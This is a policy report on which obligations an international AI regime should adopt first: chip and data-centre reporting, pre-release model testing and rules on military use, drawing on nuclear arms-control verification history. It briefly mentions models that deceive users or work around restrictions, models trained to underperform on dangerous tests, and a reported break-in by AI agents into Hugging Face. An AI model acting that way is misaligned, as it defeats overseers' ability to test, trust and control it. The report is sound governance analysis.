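# Which Obligations Should Come First in an International AI Regime: Chip Reporting, Model Testing and Rules on Use

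## The three kinds of obligation and where international AI rules stand

An international regime is a set of rules that several states accept, together with the institutions that check whether those states follow them. Such regimes exist for nuclear energy and chemical weapons but not for artificial intelligence (AI), although researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed many designs. The designs differ in detail but draw on the same few obligations: to report computing hardware, to test AI systems, and to keep AI out of certain decisions. Rival states rarely accept a whole design at once, so this report asks which obligations should come first.

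Which obligation should come first depends largely on what other states can check and on whether one obligation makes the next easier to agree on. Judging either requires some knowledge of how developers build AI systems.

### Training, chips and tests

Developers call a modern AI system a model. It is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. During training, a computer feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model is a large, concentrated effort, while inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users and the time the model spends on each problem.

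Both consist largely of multiplications and additions. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it takes. AI chips carry out enormous numbers of these operations at once. The H100, released by the American company Nvidia in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) per second. Since chips vary in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two. Developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster, housed in a data centre with a large power supply and cooling.

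A training run on a cluster of 100,000 H100s that lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of the cluster's top speed performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP threshold is the number of training operations above which some duty applies, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover this run and one of 10²⁷ would not. The same cluster could also spend those 90 days on inference, and a regulator could not tell from a chip count which of the two it had been used for.

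In a model evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score the results. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions. Success on a capability test shows that the model can do the task, but a model may fail only because it lacked the right tools, instructions or time.

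### One obligation from each layer

The obligations fall into three layers according to what they cover. The compute layer covers chips, data centres and the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a treaty obliges each state to report every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The government would collect figures from the companies that own the data centres and submit them in a report, called a declaration. Other states would then need verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping the agreement. An inspector could visit the data centre, count racks, read serial numbers and compare them with the chipmaker's sales records. Power use is another clue, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. A violation would be a large cluster that appears in no declaration, or a declared site that holds many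 more chips than the state reported.

Testing belongs to the evaluation layer. The sample rule here is a permission gate, under which a developer must pass agreed tests before it releases a model. A milder version would require the developer to run the tests and report the scores, but let the company decide whether to release. The developer reports to a national testing body, which informs the other states. An inspector examines the scores, the records of how the testers worked, and evidence that the model they tested is the one the company released. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show whether the two models are the same.

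Some violations of the testing rule are simple, such as releasing a model without testing it or concealing a bad result. Others are harder to prove, such as training a model to do badly on the dangerous parts of the test. A test can also fail without anyone cheating, if a model passes and users find after its release that it can do what the test was supposed to rule out. Before any of this, states would have to agree on the tests and the pass mark.

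A rule that no AI may decide to launch nuclear weapons belongs to the use layer, which covers what people may use AI for, whatever the model. China and the United States stated something close to it in November 2024, though not in a treaty. Only the armed forces know the relevant facts, so a state would report on its own doctrine and procedures. An inspector would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most secret, and a technician could change the software the day after the visit. A violation, meaning a launch decision without a human, might come to light only after the launch. In the rule's favour, it needs no threshold or test, and each government has its own reasons to keep that decision in human hands.

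The layers also depend on one another to different degrees. Testing benefits a good deal from chip reporting. A regime could use a FLOP threshold to determine which models need testing, and a state that does not know where its rival's large clusters are cannot tell whether the rival's developers have submitted all their models. The nuclear rule benefits very little from either, and states could adopt it alone.

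### What exists in December 2026

No binding treaty limits the computation that a state or company may use for AI, and none requires states to report their chips to one another. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on computation.

The United Nations' work on AI consists of gathering evidence and exchanging views. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its two new bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and a three-year remit, and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It presented its first report in July 2026. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, saying this would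 politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were invited, along with companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not negotiate commitments. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. There are firmer proposals, including a UN roadmap that begins with testing. The consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest how governments might receive them. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and expertise. Most other groups put safety first. A government that wants access to AI is likely to ask what it would get in return for accepting a duty to report or to test.

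Other groupings have formed outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is nonbinding. The US State Department has invited bids to build a system that would record the provenance of chip shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. This is perhaps the arrangement between states that comes closest to the compute layer, but it is meant to speed up trade among partners and would not give rivals any information.

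Testing before release is mostly voluntary in the United States, which leads the field. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An American negotiator who proposed an international rule requiring permission before release would be asking other states to accept something that Washington has declined to impose at home. The European Union has a binding AI law, but this summer it deferred the law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

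### The talks between the United States and China

Any serious regime needs the United States and China. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for roughly 15 per cent, so an agreement between the two would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power.

In Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, before a summit in Washington, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that at the meeting the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. One such incident had occurred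 in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the idea as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Those controls were the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

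Analysts saw some value in this modest step. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the mechanism would require the two sides only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He said it would need named points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have a patchy record. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two sides would use the new channel effectively, and noted that the plan left out the private sector, whose models would presumably cause most of the incidents.

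The Washington summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced that they would set up an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Their texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026", and the American text used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither passage defined an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that it could still find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

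Testing entered the talks that month. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The exchange would not oblige anyone to run a test, but it would be useful preparation for the evaluation layer, since states that have never compared methods would struggle to agree on a pass mark.

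Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

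This is a rule on use, broader than the nuclear example above. It is also very loose, because "involved" could mean that an officer chooses the target or that an officer presses a button after a machine has chosen it. The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin released in Shenzhen commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). More than a week later, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

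So far, the two governments have gone furthest on use, have begun to discuss testing, and have left out chips. The incident channel falls outside all three kinds of obligation because it would carry reports of things that have already gone wrong, and would not require hardware or test results to be reported beforehand.

The omission of chips will be hard to fix while the export dispute lasts. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A reporting duty would only require holders to declare their chips, not restrict who may buy them. But Beijing would have reason to fear that a list of its clusters would show Washington where the export controls were failing. Washington has treated the controls as a way to keep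 its lead, and would be wary of any talks on chips that gave Beijing a chance to bargain over them.

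## Starting with what can be checked

China and the United States have so far agreed most readily on rules that neither can check. An argument from arms control supports the opposite order, in which states first adopt obligations each can verify and postpone the rest until someone works out how to verify them.

The argument starts from a government's fear that it will keep a promise while its rival breaks it. Baker (2023) explained in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* how weak checking feeds that fear. When cheating is hard to detect, a state has less reason to comply and more reason to cheat before others do, and the others are less likely to stop it in time. Starting with a checkable obligation eases these problems and gives inspectors practice. It also gives each government a record of the other's conduct to use when it considers the next obligation.

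### Four considerations that fix an order

The order of obligations should depend heavily on whether others can check compliance. It should also depend on what each obligation needs in place first, how long that takes to build, whether the opportunity to adopt the obligation is closing, and how hard a mistake would be to reverse.

A permission gate cannot work until states have agreed on the tests and found people able to run them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analyst made a similar point about OpenAI's published blueprint for US federal rules, which looked like a list of obligations but was, in the analyst's words, "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

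Some of this groundwork takes months and some takes years. A government could ask the owners of its large data centres for chip counts fairly quickly. Showing what those chips are computing, without exposing a company's secrets, would take devices that engineers have yet to build or test against determined cheating. Tests of dangerous capabilities are immature too. *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls evaluating the most advanced models a difficult problem and suggests that evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed development. This is circular, because governments would probably want good test results before they accepted a slowdown.

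Delay can also close off an option. Three states negotiated the first nuclear test ban in 1963. The complete ban that negotiators drafted in the 1990s could take effect only if 44 named countries ratified it. Supporters of early chip reporting have a similar worry, since only a few firms now make the most advanced chips and a registry would be easier to start while that lasts.

Some mistakes last longer than others. If a chip registry proved useless, governments could stop filling it in, although their rivals would still know where the data centres were. Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them, so wrongly permitting a release may be permanent, whereas a wrong refusal lasts only until the next test. Rules can also be hard to remove. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) weighed this problem in California's law on advanced AI, where acting early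 may entrench bad policy but waiting leaves the risk in place.

These considerations often conflict. Because a bad model release cannot be undone, there is reason to require permission for releases early, but the tests are still immature, which favours waiting. The opportunity to introduce chip reporting is closing, but the tools for checking what the chips do are still missing. The nuclear launch rule needs almost no preparation and would be easy to correct, but other states could hardly check whether it was being followed.

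States can resolve part of the conflict by deciding separately when to start preparing for an obligation and when it takes effect. Suppose a chip registry takes one year to prepare and trustworthy tests take six. States that want both as soon as possible should start work on the tests at once, even though the registry will take effect five years earlier. Ordering obligations by verifiability settles which one binds first, but it offers little guidance on where to spend money first.

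### The test bans

Over the long history of nuclear test limits, states dealt first with the part of the problem they could check. Public alarm about testing grew out of fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Test-ban proposals followed in 1955. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, a history published with the treaty text, verification was the most persistent obstacle from then on.

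From the start, Moscow wanted a nuclear test ban treaty first and verification afterwards, while Washington wanted the two together. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that they could ban tests immediately and without international controls, because no country could explode a nuclear weapon without others recording it. Eisenhower replied that disarmament plans needed inspection and control "to be effective, and not simply a mirage".

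In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries meeting in Geneva agreed on a design for a control system for a nuclear test ban. It had 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and 10 on ships, with on-site inspections where instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake. New data from American underground tests then showed that the instruments were worse at telling them apart than the experts had believed, particularly for events below 4.75 on the Richter scale. The United States concluded that inspections were even more necessary. It insisted on at least seven a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would allow at most three.

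Meanwhile the three powers had stopped testing without any agreed checks. Their moratorium began in November 1958 and lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. The moratorium was weak because any party could leave at any time without breaking a legal commitment. Better verification would not have saved it, since the Soviet Union ended it openly.

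According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Britain and the United States proposed a version of a ban on only those nuclear tests that everyone could detect in April 1959, and again in 1961 and 1962. Moscow refused until 2 July 1963, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both sides thought their existing instruments could monitor those places. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days that month, and it entered into force on 10 October. Underground tests remained legal as long as their debris stayed inside the testing country's borders.

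Verifiability explains what the Limited Test Ban Treaty covered, but not why the two sides signed in 1963 when the same bargain had been on offer four years earlier. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, linked the decision to sign to public anger over fallout and to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which left both governments eager to ease tensions.

The treaty ended open-air testing by the three states that negotiated it, but they went on testing underground. By the yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 136 underground explosions up to the end of 1963 and 1,199 after that. Their average for tests of every kind rose from about 31 a year in 1945–1963 to about 41 a year in 1964–1992. The earlier average is low partly because it includes the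 moratorium and the years before the Soviet Union had the bomb. France and China, which did not sign, exploded 69 devices in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980.

The partial ban also weakened the pressure for a complete one. Kimball and Boese observed that it removed the most visible part of the arms race and so unexpectedly reduced public and official interest in going further. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, President Kennedy had also promised an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. This gave the laboratories a larger stake in the tests that a second treaty would have banned.

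It is hard to judge whether a complete ban would otherwise have followed. By early 1963 the two sides were only about four inspections a year apart, which suggests that a complete ban was within reach. But when Western negotiators arrived in Moscow that July, Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection, saying it would help spies, so by then the alternative to a partial ban was probably no ban.

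The next stage came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Seismometers abroad can detect an explosion of that size, but estimating its yield from the tremor requires knowledge of the surrounding rock. The two sides therefore agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on particular explosions. This was the first time either had given the other data on its weapons tests, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because no one could predict a bomb's yield exactly.

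Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for years. Talks on better verification began only in November 1987. The following year, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of these experiments led to ratification. A new protocol allowed on-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons and close-range measurement of the shock wave for those above 50. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test, when there was very little testing left to inspect.

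In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, tried to reach a complete ban sooner by proposing to amend the 1963 treaty to cover all tests. Any amendment needed the approval of all three original parties, and at a conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block this one. A separate treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, it lacked nine of the ratifications it needs, including that of Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

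The monitoring system went ahead anyway, because states can host sensors on their own territory without a treaty in force. It has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. No other country has tested since 1998. The on-site inspections that divided the two sides in 1963 are still unavailable. The organisation can carry them out only once the treaty is in force, and each one will need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council.

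### Missile treaties, from satellites to inspectors

Early missile agreements covered what states could check by national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Later agreements also allowed foreign inspectors.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | What it limited | Agreed means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | October 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means |
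| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | Long-range launchers and bombers, with lower limits for those carrying several warheads | National technical means |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, inspections, resident monitors |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | National technical means, inspections, resident monitors |
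| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | National technical means, inspections |

The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) for fear of espionage, so the negotiators limited objects that satellites could count, such as missile silos, which are large and do not move. Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit them. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, much as they had moved their nuclear tests underground. SALT II, which would have capped launchers for such missiles, never entered into force, although both sides complied with it until 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

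The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty brought foreign inspectors to missile bases. It also let each side station about 30 monitors outside a missile assembly plant in the other's territory, where they checked large objects leaving the plant and X-rayed some of them. Three years later the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) extended inspections to the long-range missiles that both countries relied on for deterrence. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. Under New START, officials opened the front end of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

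In Baker's reading of this sequence, states accepted more intrusive checks as the stakes rose. Experience with the INF inspections may well explain why START followed so quickly. The 15 years between SALT I and the INF Treaty are harder to explain this way. Soviet governments refused inspections for most of that period, then accepted them under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West.

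That sequence has since reversed. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) concluded from the INF dispute that governments should raise suspicions early and privately in a treaty's consultative commission, because a public accusation tends to harden into a fixed position.

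### Wording an obligation so that others can check it

How easily others can check an obligation depends partly on how negotiators word it. The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, so a single flight test at a forbidden range was evidence of a violation. START I allowed each side a certain number of missiles and warheads, so inspectors had to count them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the parties needed a separate understanding about accidental breaches.

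In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, an international group that included several Chinese researchers, examined in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how governments could turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. An inspector would not know what to look for in the claim "developers will train AI responsibly", but would have a number to check in "this developer used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train this model", and a file and a date in "testers ran the agreed tests on the weights with this digital fingerprint before release". The group discussed three complementary ways of checking such claims, which rely broadly on oversight by people and institutions, on technical proofs, and on computing infrastructure. They found that the methods vary in maturity and called for research on verification that both the US and China could trust.

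Rewording a commitment to make it checkable helps only if the evidence exists and its owner is willing to share it. The understanding on military AI that Washington announced in November would be hard to reword in this way. A claim such as "an officer approved each strike before the weapon fired" is precise enough, but checking it would require combat records that no armed force is likely to hand over.

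Researchers have begun to sort possible AI agreements by how readily states could check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by a team led from Oxford, concludes that states could check some agreements with existing hardware but would need major investment before they could check others. This sorting can leave out the more basic condition that states must want the agreement. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gave the example of a deal in which the United States and China would each declare large training runs in advance. Such a deal depends on both governments gaining from reduced surprise. If either believed that a lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, it would have a reason to conceal its runs however good the checks were.

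### Whether weak systems grow stronger

Baker compared verification under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet missile treaties and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, and it followed a weaker one. The weaker systems failed, most seriously when IAEA safeguards missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. Baker recommended that governments build a limited verification system for AI early, with powers they can extend when there is political will, and called for ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets.

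The strongest systems have a clean record, but Baker knew of only a handful of serious attempts to cheat under them, and acknowledged that the public would not know about a programme that stayed secret. The INF Treaty had been in force for 26 years before the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and it is unclear how long the violation had gone unnoticed.

There is also a selection problem. Every strong system in Baker's comparison developed from a weak one, but a negotiator cannot infer from this how many weak systems become strong. Estimating that would require also counting the agreements that began weak and stayed weak.

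*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, gives a rough picture of the verification provisions in 31 arms control agreements. They scored each agreement's provisions from 0 to 100 during a two-day research event in April 2026, organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The score combines six features, including how far inspectors can go and whether inspections start automatically or only on request. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START (56.8), the INF Treaty (53.7) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.8). The Antarctic Treaty (17.4) and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed (13.8) were at the low end.

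The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. It entered into force in 1975 without inspections, and an effort to add a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Half a century on, it remains a clear example of a treaty that started shallow and never deepened, though it covers weapons at least as frightening as those START covered.

Wan and colleagues found that agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. They attributed the highest scores to political symmetry, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand checks of each other. Agreements among many states had weaker verification even when the weapons were as dangerous. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what its inspectors achieve. An AI deal between the United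 States and China would have the advantage of only two parties, but it would lack symmetry because the United States has about five times as much of the leading computing power. The researchers thought reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events were more feasible for AI than deep access to models or training data.

### Shallow first steps, and what they lock in

Political scientists have disputed whether modest agreements lead to demanding ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. If they are right, a good record under a shallow agreement is weak evidence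 that the same states would keep a demanding one. The 1963 test ban fits this account quite well, since no party is known to have clearly violated it and it let them keep developing weapons through underground tests.

In a later article, published in 1998, the three also questioned the hope that a broad, shallow agreement would gradually win over its reluctant members. They argued that a regime tends to end up deeper if it starts with a few states that want strong rules and admits others later. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because a group of like-minded allies could adopt strict chip reporting right away but would leave out China, whose clusters Washington most wants to know about.

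Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) shows why governments that are unsure who will gain from an agreement may protect themselves against a bad first bargain by giving it a fixed term, seeing how it works, and then renegotiating. Her main example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The 1963 test ban has unlimited duration and no such built-in review, and any of its three original parties can veto an amendment. But a fixed term can also let limits lapse, as New START's limits on warheads did when its term ran out.

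Johannes Urpelainen was more hopeful about small steps. In work on climate policy, he argued that early, modest gains can change domestic politics by creating groups that benefit from the policy and press for more of it. The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a treaty that deepened, as states repeatedly tightened their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals after 1987.

The history of the test bans suggests that this mechanism can work in either direction. The groups that gained from the 1963 treaty included the weapons laboratories, which wanted more underground tests. A negotiator choosing a first obligation for AI could usefully ask who would defend it. A chip registry would need auditors, customs officers and engineers, whose work would give them a reason to want better data. Chipmakers and cloud companies could also find it in their interest to defend a rule that counts their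 chips but doesn't cover what customers do with them.

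## Reporting chips and training runs as the first stage

A first stage focused on compute would have five parts. Chipmakers would report what they produce, owners would register the chips they hold, and states would declare the data centres that house them. Inspectors would check these records against what is on site. Developers would give notice before starting any training run above a FLOP threshold.

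Most of the checking is bookkeeping. A chip that leaves the factory ends up installed, in storage, in transit or scrapped, and if the records don't show which, it is missing. Suppose chipmakers report that they delivered 500,000 chips to customers in one country. The country declares 460,000 installed, 15,000 in storage or transit and 5,000 scrapped. That leaves 20,000 unexplained, a gap that the country's declaration alone would not reveal. In 90 days, 20,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a serious training run.

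### From the factory to the data centre

Production is the easiest point at which to count chips, because fewer than 20 plants make leading AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI by Scher and Thiergart (2024). Records would start at the plants that etch chips onto silicon wafers, and would follow each batch to the firms that package the chips with memory and build them into servers. At each handover, the sender and the receiver would both record the serial numbers, a practice known as chain of custody. An inspector could compare a plant's reported output with its capacity, and one firm's shipments with the next firm's receipts. A chipmaker might still record good chips as defective and sell them secretly, or a distributor might report a theft that never happened.

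Reporting chips and training runs needs no new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, finds that customs data already work as a cross-check. Analysts can use them to identify the intermediary countries through which traders evade export controls. The harder problem is that each country would depend on records it doesn't control. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so China would depend on records kept by a firm that already follows American export rules, while the United States would depend on China's account of what Chinese plants produce.

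The registry would record each chip's identifier, type, owner and location, and anyone who sold a chip would have to enter the new owner. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set it up in less than a year. Ansari is slightly more cautious and rates it as needing engineering work but no fundamental research.

Registry entries are most likely to become inaccurate after the first sale. A buyer may be a shell company, or may resell the chips without telling anyone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that checking corporate filings for links to banned companies is an effective way for exporters to screen buyers before a sale, but cannot monitor the chips afterwards. The registry would therefore become out of date unless someone visited the chips or the chips could report their own location.

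A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a timed message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have a different device answer from the declared location. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state, and estimated that a system that does would take two to four years to develop.

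Declarations of data centres would fill the largest gap in what outsiders know, which is where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them, but had located only 15 per cent in specific buildings. Its search covered large sites, and a thorough one would find more.

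Each declaration would give a site's address, owner, power supply, and the number and type of its chips. Other states could find the biggest sites on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers like those on a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. This limit comes from a single open study, whose software recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

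Negotiators would also have to decide whether states must report buildings or chips. If a rule covered only sites above 10,000 chips, a state could be tempted to build several smaller ones, and developers are getting better at training one model across distant sites. A rule covering every data centre would apply to tens of thousands of buildings, most of which hold no AI chips and some of which run a government's classified networks. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart preferred to track the chips and to search for secret buildings as a supplement.

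### What inspectors can establish

Inspecting a declared site takes little equipment. Inspectors choose entries at random from the register, go to the racks and look for the chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips has gone, n random checks will find at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a state had registered 3 million chips and moved 32,000 of them, about 1 per cent, to a secret site, 300 random checks across the register would find at least one missing chip 96 per cent of the time. One empty slot might only mean a repair, so inspectors would want to find several before they accused anyone. Even so, a few thousand checks a year would make large-scale diversion from declared sites very risky.

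The calculation holds only if inspectors choose the sample and arrive before the operator can put chips back. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggested adding cameras inside data centres and monitored exits like those START I provided for at missile plants. Inspectors must also be able to tell a real chip from a dummy. Each H100 leaves the factory with its own secret key, so it could identify itself by signing a message, which is harder to forge than a label.

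Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, and Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could begin counting chips within a year. Inspection is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that inspectors who work alongside data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible at sites where inspectors are present, but a sample drawn from the register cannot include unregistered chips.

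### Notice of training runs

Before a large run, a developer would tell its government how much computation it planned to use, on which cluster and for how long, and the government would pass this on to the other parties. Governments have some experience with such rules. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI law places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In Ansari's assessment, the American order showed that officials can administer such reports, but neither it nor the European law included an independent technical way to check the figures.

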